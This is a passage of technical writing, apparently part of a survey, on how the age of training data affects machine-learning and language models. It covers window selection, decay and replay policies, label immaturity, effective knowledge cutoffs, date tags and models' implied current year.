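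Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, use a similar idea to decide how much past data to use when testing models. For each window, they estimate the chance error from the spread of the data. They estimate the bias by comparing the window's average with that of each shorter window and subtracting what chance could explain. They then pick the window with the smallest sum of the two. If the loss is bounded and the examples are independent, the method's error is within a logarithmic factor of the best window's error bound, whatever the pattern of drift. To choose between two models, they apply the method to the difference between the models' losses, because much of the variation that affects both models cancels out.

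Other methods avoid a window with a sharp cutoff. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) breaks a series into components at different time scales, removes the small ones as noise, and gets a guarantee similar to Mazzetto and Upfal's. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) gives each period a weight and models drift as many small random changes. When chance error dominates, pooling all the data is best. When drift dominates and each period depends only on the one before, most of the weight goes to the latest period. Under a slightly more complicated pattern of drift, the weights decay exponentially with age.

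Mazzetto and Upfal, and Han and colleagues, bound the error on the distribution that produced the latest data, but a model in use is applied to data from the next one. In the moving-average example, even a window of one period leaves a bias of δ. Capponi and colleagues consider the next period and prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid an error proportional to the difference between the past and the present.

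### When recent data misleads

Older data can help when recent examples are few and change is slow, but it can mislead when change is more abrupt. Han and colleagues estimated the weekly share of deep-learning papers among machine-learning papers on arXiv, which drifted slowly. Each week supplied 15 papers for making estimates from windows of different lengths and five for choosing between them. Choosing with only the latest week's five papers gave an average squared error of 0.0067, against 0.0017 with the latest 64 weeks. In 16 years of apartment sales in Dubai, prices moved more abruptly. Choosing models by their results on the latest four months gave an error of 0.069, against 0.095 with the whole history. Their adaptive method, which selects the window automatically, had errors of 0.0024 on the papers and 0.071 on the apartments. It did not beat the best fixed window in either test,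 but it came fairly close.

A passing event can look like a lasting change. Suppose the average in the earlier example was 0 for nine periods and jumped to 1 in the tenth, with σ² = 1 and m = 10 as before. The table shows the error in predicting the eleventh period.

| | Latest period only | All ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| The jump lasts | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| The average returns to 0 | 1.10 | 0.02 |

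The data are identical in both cases, so no rule based on the data alone can identify the better window. An adaptive method would detect the jump and discard the first nine periods, which would be right for a new tax law but wrong for a one-week craze, like the tweets about a television cooking programme that filled the hate-speech test set described earlier. Knowing what caused the change helps more here than a better statistical test.

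Conditions can also recur, as the seasons do, but a training window that reaches back to last winter also includes the summer. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't make use of seasons and leave that to future work. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm can handle a narrower case. In their example, the correct labels in two small regions flip back and forth, so the rule changes by Δ at every step, but no past version differs from the current one by more than Δ. Methods that assume steady drift would discard most of the history, but theirs can use all of it.

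A long record of river flow can be useful even when the climate is changing. Yu and Tolson (2025), in *Empirical Evidence of the Importance of Data Recency in LSTM-Based Rainfall-Runoff Modeling*, cite studies in which longer records improved neural-network forecasts because they covered a wider range of conditions. But they also cite a 2022 study by Shen and colleagues in which leaving out the oldest data improved streamflow predictions.

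Finally, recent labels may still change. Many recent loans that will default have not done so yet, so a dataset that counts every loan without a default as good makes recent loans look safer than they are. Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, trained models on mortgage data labeled this way. For the six most recent years of loans, the models typically predicted default rates that were 59–66% too low.

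Adaptive windows make this problem worse. Suppose that 10% of loans default within seven years, whatever year they start in. Of 1,000 loans from the latest year, 100 will default, but only 20 have done so yet. Of 1,000 loans from the year before, 40 have defaulted. The observed default rates are 2% and 4%. With enough loans, an adaptive method detects this difference, mistakes the effect of loan age for drift, and keeps only the latest year, which gives an estimate of 2%. Yin and colleagues prove that more data makes this failure more likely.

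Their remedy is to weight each year's loans by their maturity, the share of their eventual defaults expected to have appeared by now. In the example, the loans count as 1,000 × 0.2 + 1,000 × 0.4 = 600, so 60 defaults give the correct rate of 10%. On mortgages, correcting for maturity cut the error in predicted default rates by more than half after 2012, and by 18–42% during the housing crisis of 2006–2012. It cut the error by 73% on small-business loans and 91% on federal civil court cases.

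The correction assumes that new loans default at the same speed as old ones. If they default 30% faster, an estimate made after two years can overstate the seven-year rate by 19%, because it counts early defaults as extra ones. Similar delays occur in fraud detection, medicine and online sales. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) adds that the wait helps predict the outcome, since a customer who hasn't bought after seven days is less likely to buy at all.

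Recent text can also contain errors that haven't been corrected yet, such as a mistake in a news article or a bug in new code. A language model trained on the early version learns the mistake as if it were a real change in the world. Yin and colleagues could estimate maturity from older loans, whose outcomes were known. To do the same for text, a developer would need to know how long corrections usually take. The edit history of a Wikipedia article can show this, but most web pages don't record their corrections.

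## How much weight should older data get in practice?

Finding the best window requires comparing models trained on many windows. Few developers can afford to do this for a large language model, so most choose a simple policy. These policies differ in which examples they keep, how much each example counts, and whether training starts from scratch or continues from an existing model.

### The main policies

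Cumulative training starts from scratch and gives every example up to the cutoff the same weight. Developers of language models usually train this way, on many years of web crawls at once. This method keeps the most data, but under concept drift it also keeps the most examples that have become wrong.

Recent-window training drops everything older than a fixed age, which also reduces computation. Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict failures of hard disks and computing jobs in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, and found that retraining them on only the most recent data used up to 25% less energy than retraining on the full history. Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) trained a model of customer activity at the bank Revolut in *PRAGMA*, using 25 months of events from 2023 to 2025. They reasoned that older events may reflect product features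 that no longer matter, while too narrow a range would leave out less common patterns.

Gradual decay keeps all the data but gives an example less weight as it ages. The usual form has a half-life *h*, the time in which the weight falls by half:

weight = 2^(−age/h)

A training program can multiply the loss on each example by its weight or draw older examples less often. Either way, decay limits the effective sample size, however long the history is. With monthly data and a half-life of 12 months, a weighted average over an unlimited history has the same variance as an equally weighted average of about 35 months.

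The rate of decay can also depend on the example. Photographs of mobile phones become outdated faster than photographs of mountains, so a single half-life for both is a compromise.

Replay is for updating an existing model. A model that continues training on new data alone tends to lose some of what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Replay mixes older data back in to prevent this. Suppose the update in month *t* has room for B tokens. The simplest rule takes a share α of them from the current month and spreads the rest evenly over the earlier months:

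tokens from each earlier month = (1 − α) · B / (t − 1)

Setting α = 1 means no replay, and α = 1/t gives every month the same number of tokens.

The table shows how four of these policies would divide a training run among ten years of data, with the same amount available from each year.

| Policy | Share from the latest year | Share from the five oldest years |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative training | 10% | 50% |
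| Five-year window | 20% | 0% |
| Decay with a half-life of two years | 30% | 15% |
| One yearly update with replay, α = 1/2 | 50% | 28% |

The replay row covers only the latest update. The model has already trained on the older years, so it needs less data from those years than a model trained from scratch.

### Learning how fast each example ages

Jain and Shenoy (2022) learned the rate of decay from data in *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning*, because the look of cameras and computers changes slowly. They started with exponential decay at one rate, then replaced it with a mixture of 16 fixed rates, each twice the one before. A mixture can fall quickly at first and slowly later. Suppose half of an example's initial weight has a half-life of one year and the other half has a half-life of 16 years. After one year, the example keeps 73% of its weight. A single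 exponential with the same first-year loss would leave 21% after five years and 4% after ten, while the mixture leaves 42% and 32%.

Finally, they trained a small neural network, the scorer, to choose how much of each rate to use for each example. The main model takes a learning step on the weighted older examples, and the method measures the model's loss on a set of examples from just after the main training period. It then adjusts the scorer to reduce that loss. In effect, an old example gains weight when learning from it also improves predictions on newer examples.

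The largest test used 39 million photographs posted online between 2004 and 2014. The model had to guess which of 712 regions of the world each photograph came from. Jain and Shenoy split the photographs by date, using the first 18 million for training, the next 2 million for guiding the scorer, and the last 19 million, which covered five years, for testing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each test year. The middle row is the best of the competing methods, which chooses examples by how much the model can still learn from them and ignores their age.

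| Training method | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 45.9 | 45.4 | 44.1 | 42.7 | 41.0 |
| Best rival method | 47.2 | 46.7 | 46.0 | 44.6 | 43.3 |
| Learned decay | 49.1 | 48.7 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 47.2 |

The advantage of learned decay over equal weights grew from 3.2 points in the first year to 6.2 in the fifth, a relative gain of 15%. Over the whole test period, the model with learned decay lost 1.9 points, compared with 4.9 for the model with equal weights. A single rate of decay beat equal weights, a mixture of rates beat a single rate, and a separate mixture for each photograph beat a shared one.

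According to Google's account of the work, learned decay gives up some accuracy on the distant past for better accuracy on later data, which is reasonable if nobody will use the model on old photographs. On the five datasets of the Wild-Time benchmark, it was 2.7 to 3.6 points more accurate than equal weights on later data, and also slightly more accurate on data from the training period. On the school portraits, however, another method reached 83.7% on later years, compared with 82.8% for learned decay.

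The method takes 20–50% longer than ordinary training. It also needs labeled examples that are newer than the rest, and it can only pick up changes that already appear in those examples. Most of these tests are classification tasks with one label per example, so they provide little evidence about pretraining a language model, where one page may contain both a dated price and a permanent fact.

### One model updated for eleven years

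The largest test of replay on web text is *TiC-LM* (2025), by Li, Armandpour and colleagues. They sorted 114 Common Crawl snapshots, from May 2013 to July 2024, by month and removed near-duplicates only within each month. A model with 3 billion parameters first trained on 110 billion tokens from May 2013. It then received 113 updates of about 2.9 billion tokens each, one for each later snapshot in chronological order, for a total of 440 billion tokens. With α = 1/2, the last update took almost 1.5 billion tokens from July 2024 and about 13 million from each earlier snapshot.

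The alternative was to train a new model from scratch about every two years on all the data up to that point. Li and colleagues trained seven such models, which together processed 1.16 trillion tokens, about 2.6 times as many as the updated model.

The table below shows each model's loss on held-out web pages minus the loss of a reference model trained from scratch on all months up to July 2024. Lower is better, and a negative figure means the model did better than the reference. The last three columns give averages for the months before each model's latest data, the latest month itself, and the months after it.

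| Training | Tokens (billions) | Older months | Latest month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on new data only | 440 | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Replay, α = 1/2 | 440 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Replay, α = 1/2, shrinking learning rate | 440 | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Replay, α = 1/t | 440 | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Retraining every two years | 1,160 | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

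Without replay, the model did best on the latest month but forgot the older ones. Replay with α = 1/2 prevented most of the forgetting but made the model slightly worse on the latest month. Li and colleagues also lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, with each successive update. With both changes, the updated model matched the retrained series on older months and beat it on the latest month and the months after it. Two methods that penalise a model for moving away from its previous state did much less to prevent forgetting.

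Updating takes less computing than retraining for a developer who wants a current model throughout the eleven years. But a developer who wants only one model, in July 2024, can train it from scratch with half as much computing, because the last of the seven retrained models processed 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated model. When Li and colleagues gave the updated model 220 billion tokens in total, it fell behind the retrained series on all three measures (0.025, 0.055 and 0.171 with α = 1/2 and the shrinking learning rate).

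Replay with α = 1/2 also favours new data less than it appears to. Early snapshots are replayed in every later update, while the last one appears only once, so by the end the second snapshot has supplied about five times as many tokens as the last. Under this rule, the newest data has the most influence mainly because it comes last in training, not because of its amount.

### Why one share doesn't suit every domain

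Li and colleagues also tested the models on more specialised text, including documentation for the Python libraries PyTorch (machine learning) and NumPy (numerical computing) and accepted answers from two question-and-answer sites. The figures below are for the period nearest to each model's latest data, again relative to the reference model. They are differences in log perplexity, so 0.1 means a perplexity about 10% higher.

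| Test | New data only | Replay, α = 1/2 | Replay, α = 1/t | Retraining every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| Stack Overflow (programming) | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |

Giving every month of data the same share of training raised perplexity on PyTorch by about 13% compared with training on new data alone, but lowered it on mathematics by about 5%. Replaying older data hurt performance on Stack Overflow and helped on NumPy.

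PyTorch came out in 2016, and its documentation in the tests dates from 2021 to 2024. The snapshots from 2013 to 2015 can't contain anything about it, but heavy replay uses much of each update on them. NumPy dates from 1995 and featured most prominently in the earlier crawls, so without replay, the models improved on its documentation until about 2016 and then gradually forgot it. Snapshots from before February 2016 were also the most useful for the mathematics site.

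The usual summary, that replay helps in slow-changing domains and hurts in fast-changing ones, explains only part of the pattern. If slow change were the only factor in mathematics, old and new snapshots would be about equally useful. The old ones were better, which suggests that they contained more pages about mathematics, or better ones. That would be a corpus-selection effect, and a developer could get the same benefit by collecting more mathematics today.

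Li and colleagues also varied α with 220 billion tokens. Giving just 10% of each update to old data (α = 0.9) cut the excess on older months nearly in half, from 0.072 to 0.039, and raised it on the latest month only from 0.027 to 0.029. Lowering α to 0.5 reduced the excess on older months further, to 0.024, but raised it on the latest month to 0.042. On PyTorch, the excess rose steadily with more replay, from 0.083 at α = 0.9 to 0.171 at α = 0.1, while on NumPy it fell from 0.072 to 0.045. Li and colleagues recommend an α of about 0.5 or slightly higher as a compromise.

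They also tested gradual decay. The latest month made up half of each update, the ten months before it made up a quarter, and each older group of ten months made up half as much as the group after it. On the web pages, this did worse on all three measures than spreading 30% of each update evenly over all the earlier months (α = 0.7). The test covered only one decay rate and one model size.

The policies differed little in general ability. Averaged over 22 standard tasks, such as answering science questions and choosing a sensible ending to a story, the final models scored 49.6% without replay and 50.1% with α = 1/2. The reference model scored 50.6%, and the original model from May 2013 already scored 48.5%. The date of the training data matters much less on these tasks than on tests of recent text.

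### Replay that nobody planned

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, reached a more positive conclusion about updating on new data alone. They took six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained them further on parts of FineWeb-Edu that Common Crawl had collected after each model's cutoff, and tested them on questions drawn from daily news. The average F1 score rose by 4.3 points on events after the cutoff and by 2.7 points on events before it, with five of the six models improving in each case.

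Their explanation is that the crawls already contain replay. Only 30–40% of the addresses in these snapshots were new to Common Crawl, and FineWeb keeps a page each time it reappears in another snapshot, so the "new" data repeated much of the old. The averages also hide a lot of forgetting. Across all models and training settings, a model lost roughly 0.6 previously correct answers for each answer it gained.

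The snapshots in the eleven-year experiment also repeated pages from earlier months, yet its models forgot a great deal. The length of the experiments probably explains much of the difference in results. Öncel and colleagues used at most 16 months of crawls in a single update, while Li and colleagues made 113 updates, and forgetting became severe only after a few years. The tests also differed, and a model may still answer a question about an old event after it has become worse at predicting the wording of old web pages.

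Repeated data also gets more weight, even if no one chose to give it more. When Li and colleagues removed pages that had already appeared in recent months, results on Wikipedia improved, but NumPy's excess with α = 1/2 rose from 0.038 to 0.088. They suspect that pages about code were already scarce and that removing repeats left too few of them.

### Choosing which old examples return

Sampling evenly from earlier months treats all old text alike, but a model forgets some of it much faster than the rest. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) borrowed a schedule from flashcard software. Each time an old example comes up, they measure the model's perplexity on it. If perplexity is high, the example returns at the next training step, and if it is low, the interval before the next review grows, typically from 1 step to 6, 15 and then 38.

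One study updated a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on recent changes to Wikipedia and tested it with multiple-choice questions about the older versions. The model answered 50.2% correctly before the update and 43.0% after training on new text alone. When 20% of the training went to old articles, it scored 46.2% if they were picked at random and 51.6% if they were chosen by a schedule. The gain was far larger with a smaller model (49.0% against 25.2%), but those figures are hard to interpret because that model began with only 13.1% on questions about new text, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

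*Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the amount of replay vary as well. The method scores each old example by how much the model's loss on it has risen since the update began, and each new example by how far its loss is above that of a model trained fully on the new data. These scores determine which old and new examples go into the next training batch. At the start, the model has forgotten nothing, so nearly all of the batch is new data. Replay increases as the model begins to forget. On legal text, this method adapted the model as well as a fixed 10% of replay did and reduced forgetting by 43%.

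Both methods take more work than using a fixed share of older data. The flashcard schedule keeps a record for every example. It worked on about 32,000 old Wikipedia articles, but a web corpus has so much text that most of it would never come up for review a second time. Thede and colleagues' method has to run the model on twice as many examples as it trains on. They studied a shift from general text to legal or German text, so how well the method handles a change of date is still untested.

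### A five-year window against the whole history

For each cutoff date, Thomas and colleagues trained one model on all FineWeb text up to that date and another on only the last five years of it, then measured both models' perplexity on text from the following year. They repeated this with five training settings. The models trained on five years of text usually had lower perplexity on FineWeb and on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. On arXiv papers, neither approach was clearly better.

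Both models trained on 8.2 billion tokens, so the window didn't reduce the amount of training data. Five years of FineWeb contain far more text than a model of this size can use, so the usual argument for old data, that a larger sample reduces variance, had little force in this experiment. A model that needs every good page available would lose something by using the window, but the experiment doesn't measure how much. Thomas and colleagues advise developers to sample old data less often as it ages rather than discard it.

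They then trained each of these models a little further, each time on 1.6 million tokens of PubMed or arXiv text from a single year. At every cutoff, five-year-old text gave worse results than text from the current year. The most recent year was always best for PubMed and was best in 12 of 18 cases for arXiv.

The third experiment tested whether an organisation that can pay experts to label a fixed number of examples should spread them over all the years it has or label only recent ones. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to read a description of a software vulnerability and identify the type of programming weakness that caused it. They drew the labeled examples either from all earlier years or from the latest year only, and tested the model on the following year. They ran five random repetitions for each combination of four test years and five labeling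 budgets. The recent labels gave a higher average accuracy in all 20 combinations, by 2.63 percentage points overall.

The result is consistent, but it covers only one task and doesn't distinguish between possible causes. Some weaknesses may have become more common, or experts may have changed how they classify them. If the classification changed, some of the old labels would be wrong by current standards, and adding more of them would not help.

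### A rule for choosing

If recent data alone can't fill the training budget, these experiments suggest keeping older data but decaying its weight, with a short half-life in fast-changing domains and a long half-life or no decay in stable ones. If recent data is plentiful, a window of a few years is a sensible starting point for fast-changing domains, while stable ones can use the whole history. For updates to a model that must handle the web in general, about half new data and half replay is a reasonable default. The share of new data should be higher for text like the PyTorch documentation and lower for text like mathematics. The labeling budget should go to recent examples first, provided their labels have had time to settle.

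The rule has several weaknesses. A corpus contains both fast- and slow-changing domains, so any single share or half-life will be wrong for some of it, and separate rates for each source are likely to work better. A domain's apparent rate of change may also reflect what the crawler happened to collect in different years, as it probably did for mathematics. The pretraining experiments used models with at most 3 billion parameters. In the eleven-year experiment, the 1-billion-parameter models forgot more than the 3-billion-parameter ones, so much larger models may need less replay.

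No formula yet determines how quickly older data should lose weight. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) examines the related problem of how much each past period should count when a developer compares settings for a model. In its simulation, weighting all periods equally led to choosing the worst setting as the history grew, while concentrating the weight on a few recent periods made the choice noisy. A half-life rule avoids both extremes if the half-life is right, but how to choose it without knowing the speed of the drift remains an open problem. In practice, developers try a few values and compare the resulting models on their most recent data.

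## What does a model take from the date of its data besides newer facts?

Language models often answer with facts several years older than their training cutoff. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) measured this with 20,148 questions built from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different right answers between 2000 and 2023. When the questions didn't name a year, the answers from Llama 2, which has a September 2022 cutoff, best matched the facts of 2019. Its F1 score was 17.2 against the answers for 2022, but 55.9 when each answer could match any year since 2000. Part of that gap arises because matching one of many answers is easier than matching a single one, but many of the model's answers had clearly once been right.

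Llama 2 had learned some newer answers that it did not give by default. When the prompt named 2022 and included five example questions with answers for that year, its score rose from 17.2 to 27.4. Fine-tuning on questions with 2022 answers raised it to 27.9, though neither the training nor the test questions mentioned a year.

### Why old facts win

A language model learns from how often it sees a statement, and old statements have had more time to accumulate. Suppose a league has a new champion every year, and people write 100 web pages about each one, 50 in the year of the victory and 50 the year after. All the pages stay online. A developer trains a model on five web snapshots, taken at the end of each year from 2018 to 2022, and removes duplicates only within each snapshot.

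| Champion of | Copies in the corpus | Share of all copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 450 | 36% |
| 2019 | 350 | 28% |
| 2020 | 250 | 20% |
| 2021 | 150 | 12% |
| 2022 | 50 | 4% |

In a simplified corpus, the latest champion appears least often because old pages return in every snapshot and half the pages about the 2022 victory haven't been written yet. Real corpora are less lopsided. Pages vanish, and Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, note that people write more web pages now than they used to and also update old ones. Because these effects work in opposite directions, the most common answer could easily date from a few years before the cutoff, as it did for Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also suspected that Llama 2's corpus contained too little about the most recent years, but they couldn't check because they had no access to its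 training data.

Models don't favour old facts in every setting. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on successive versions of medical guidelines. When the study changed the year in a question to that of an earlier version, models were only 25–54% as accurate as they were on the up-to-date version. Recalling what was true in a particular past year is a different task from answering an undated question, and a model can be poor at both.

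### Measuring the effective cutoff

The effective cutoff is the date up to which a model's knowledge of a given source actually runs. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, who introduced the term, define it as the date of the version of the source that the model matches most closely. They estimated it for Wikipedia in four steps:

1. Collect about 5,000 of the most frequently edited articles, in the version that stood online in each month from April 2016 to April 2023.
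2. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. Average the results for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%.
4. Take the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

Measuring a model's perplexity on dated versions of Wikipedia requires its token probabilities but not its training data. For models trained on the Pile, an open corpus with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, perplexity was lowest on text from that month, as expected. For models trained on RedPajama, which included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, perplexity was lowest on text from mid-2019.

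To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for copies of the same Wikipedia articles. They counted a document as a copy if changing at most 20% of it would turn it into one of the monthly versions, and dated it by the closest version. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023, mostly from web crawls. Even a model whose developers had excluded Wikipedia itself learned the articles from copies on other sites, and its perplexity was lowest on versions from around January 2020.

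Removing duplicates did not solve the problem, because the usual programs missed pairs of documents that differed only in spacing or citation numbers, as well as versions of one article from different years. In one case, removing duplicates made the effective cutoff earlier. The Pile repeats its 2020 Wikipedia copy three times on purpose, and when developers removed the repeats, the older versions from web crawls counted for more. A developer can therefore make an effective cutoff later by repeating the newest version of a source.

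The lag persists in later models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to five models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, all with a December 2023 cutoff. The estimates fell between September 2018 and November 2020, three to five years before the cutoff. The method could not have given the correct date because its test articles stop at April 2023, but this explains only eight months of the lag.

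Most commercial models don't give access to the necessary probabilities, so for *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead wrote 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used a statistical method to find the dates at which the average score changed abruptly.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Dates of abrupt drops |
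|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored an average of 1.25 on questions about events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs reflect separate phases of training. But the scores of eleven models from nine developers first dropped between 19 and 26 February 2023, and separate training schedules would be unlikely to line up this closely. The developers may have used similar web data, or the questions may have become harder at that point. Refusals also lower the scores. Claude Sonnet 4 declined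 29% of the questions in the first period and 47% in the second, so some of its drop may come from training it to be cautious.

Asking a model for its own cutoff is even less reliable. In a test of models released through August 2025, Grok 4 gave a date about a year too early.

### Adding the date to the text

One remedy is to include the date with each training example. Dhingra and colleagues trained T5, an encoder-decoder language model, to fill in missing names and dates in news articles from 2010 to 2018. They trained one version on the articles alone and another on articles with a prefix such as "year: 2014". For comparison, they also trained nine models, one for each year.

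Without the date tag, the sentence "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" has several right answers in the corpus, and the model must spread its probability among them. The tag lets the model learn a separate answer for each year, even though the training examples are shuffled. The table shows F1 scores on held-out news and on statements about people's jobs, teams and offices, for the training years and the two years after.

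| Model | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 | Changing facts, 2010–18 | Changing facts, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model per year | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Date tags | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The tags added between 1.5 and 2.4 points. Asked to name the head of the UK government in 2011, the untagged model answered Theresa May, who took office later but appeared often in the training years, while the tagged model answered David Cameron. None of the models could predict facts that changed after 2018. The tagged model did better on questions about 2019 and 2020 because it carried forward more of the facts that had stayed the same. On the changing facts, tags made almost no difference to a model with 110 million parameters (20.5 with tags, 20.7 without) but added 2.1 points to one with 11 billion.

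The tag also let the model lower its confidence about future years. As Dhingra and colleagues moved the year in the prompt from 2019 towards 2029, the tagged model's confidence fell faster for facts that had changed before than for facts that had not.

Updating the tagged model also took fewer steps than retraining. When half of the new training data came from 2019 and half from earlier years, it matched a model trained from scratch after 10,000 steps instead of 300,000. Its scores on 2010–18 hardly fell as long as no more than 60% of the examples came from 2019, while the untagged model got worse on those years. With tags, a model can store a new fact under a new year instead of overwriting the old one.

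Finding the right date for a text is difficult. News articles usually have one, but the web pages in a corpus such as FineWeb come with only a crawl date. Even a correct production date can mislead, because an article from 2018 may describe events of 1990. Only 3.9% of the sentences in the news corpus explicitly mentioned a year from 2010 to 2018.

Later work has built the date into the model. *TiMoE* (2025) combines several component models and switches off those trained on data from after the date of the question. It scored about 3% higher on time-sensitive questions than general models of similar size and gave fewer outdated answers. Those models included Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, which were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the date.

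### Models that stop at a chosen year

Finance researchers have a particular reason to control the date of a model's knowledge. A model that appears to predict a stock's rise in 2018 from headlines of the time may have been trained on later text that reports the rise. They call this lookahead bias. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) addresses it with a family of chat models, each trained only on data from before a set date.

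In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, with data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions could have introduced knowledge from after their cutoffs, because most instruction datasets come from recent writers or recent models. Yan and colleagues therefore generated questions and answers from each year's documents, allowing only words from the source document and a list of connecting words.

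They then asked the models to rate 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. When the previous year's model rated each year's headlines, a one-standard-deviation rise in the rating was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the return was 33.0 basis points higher. The difference is an estimate of how much the 2024 model gained from knowing the future, though it would also include any general advantage of that model.

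Models trained on newer data show some sign of an advantage besides newer facts. The average score on seven standard tests, such as school science questions, ranged only from 39.4 to 41.8 across the cutoff years, so general ability depended little on the date. But on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to an everyday scene, the base models' scores rose fairly steadily from 48.8 for the 2013 cutoff to 54.6 for 2024. Everyday scenes did not change much in that time, so a more likely cause is a change in what the crawler collected, since later crawls cover other sites and contain more machine-written text.

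### Which knowledge depends on the training year?

A family of yearly models can also show which knowledge varies with the crawl year. In October 2026, Su, Wu and colleagues, in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, used eight models with 4 billion parameters each, trained on FineWeb text from 2017 to 2024, one model per crawl year. For each of 16,239 test questions, they measured every model's loss on the question together with its right answer. Their temporal variability score is

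TVS = (standard deviation of the eight losses) / (mean of the eight losses)

A high score means that the loss depends heavily on which year's text the model was trained on. The high-scoring questions were not mainly about current affairs. One asked when a meteoroid becomes a meteorite (when it hits the surface of a planet). A question about what changes the speed of a moving object (force) had a low score. Neither answer has changed since 2017, but the amount of crawled text about a subject can vary from year to year.

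Su and colleagues then tracked six other models during training. Early on, questions with high and low scores were about equally hard. By the end, the models did better on the high-scoring questions in 34 of 36 combinations of model and test, by 7.3 points on average, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

Some of that advantage comes from the formula. If two questions have the same spread of losses, but one has a mean loss of 1 and the other 2, the easier question gets twice the score. After an adjustment for mean loss, the gap was 6.9 points on the tests of science and academic knowledge but only 0.5 on the tests of common sense. Adjusting also for how well the yearly models chose the right answer cut the overall gap to 1.4 points. The eight models may also differ by chance, and with one model per year the score can't separate that from the effect of the year. The study is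 better evidence that the crawl year affects timeless knowledge than that this knowledge follows a distinct path through training.

### Assumptions about the present

A model also needs an estimate of the current date, which it learns partly from verb tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the prompt "In 2015 there", varying the year, and compared the probabilities of past-tense continuations ("was", "were") with those of present and future ones ("is", "are", "will"). The model's implied present was the first year for which the past tense was less probable.

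Across 13 models without instruction training, the implied present was on average 0.85 years from the pretraining cutoff, compared with 2.71 years for the method based on Wikipedia versions. The tense-based estimate is probably closer because it compares only sentences about the same year. A corpus can contain far more text about 2018 than about 2022 without affecting the estimate, as long as most sentences about 2022 use the past tense.

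Asking a model for the current year gives a different result from inferring it from the model's verb tenses. Before instruction training, OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model gave years that averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording of the question. Afterwards it always gave 2023. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to the years in the instruction data, the model gave 2223 as the current year, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

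The same split appeared when the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, specified a year. A version trained to use such a prompt was tested with every year from 1900 to 2250. It stated the intended year 94.6% of the time, but its tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Larger models did not reliably close the gap. Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time, but its tenses matched in only 53% of cases. Telling a chatbot today's date may therefore correct what it says about the date without correcting everything it assumes.

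Models also connect years with the events and people of the time. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) breaks a layer's activity in Gemma 2 2B into many simpler components, called features. It finds 31 features that respond to years in general, and others that respond to one period and its subject matter, such as the coronavirus pandemic. Inverting the 31 general features made the model favour answers that fitted "most recently" over answers for the year in the question. Changing 31 random features barely altered that preference.

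If particular words and subjects are tied to a period, training on them could change which period a model's answers reflect, even if the text mentions no dates. Zhao and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they fine-tuned Llama 2 on Natural Questions, a general question-answering dataset published in 2019, and the model's answers moved towards the facts of 2017.

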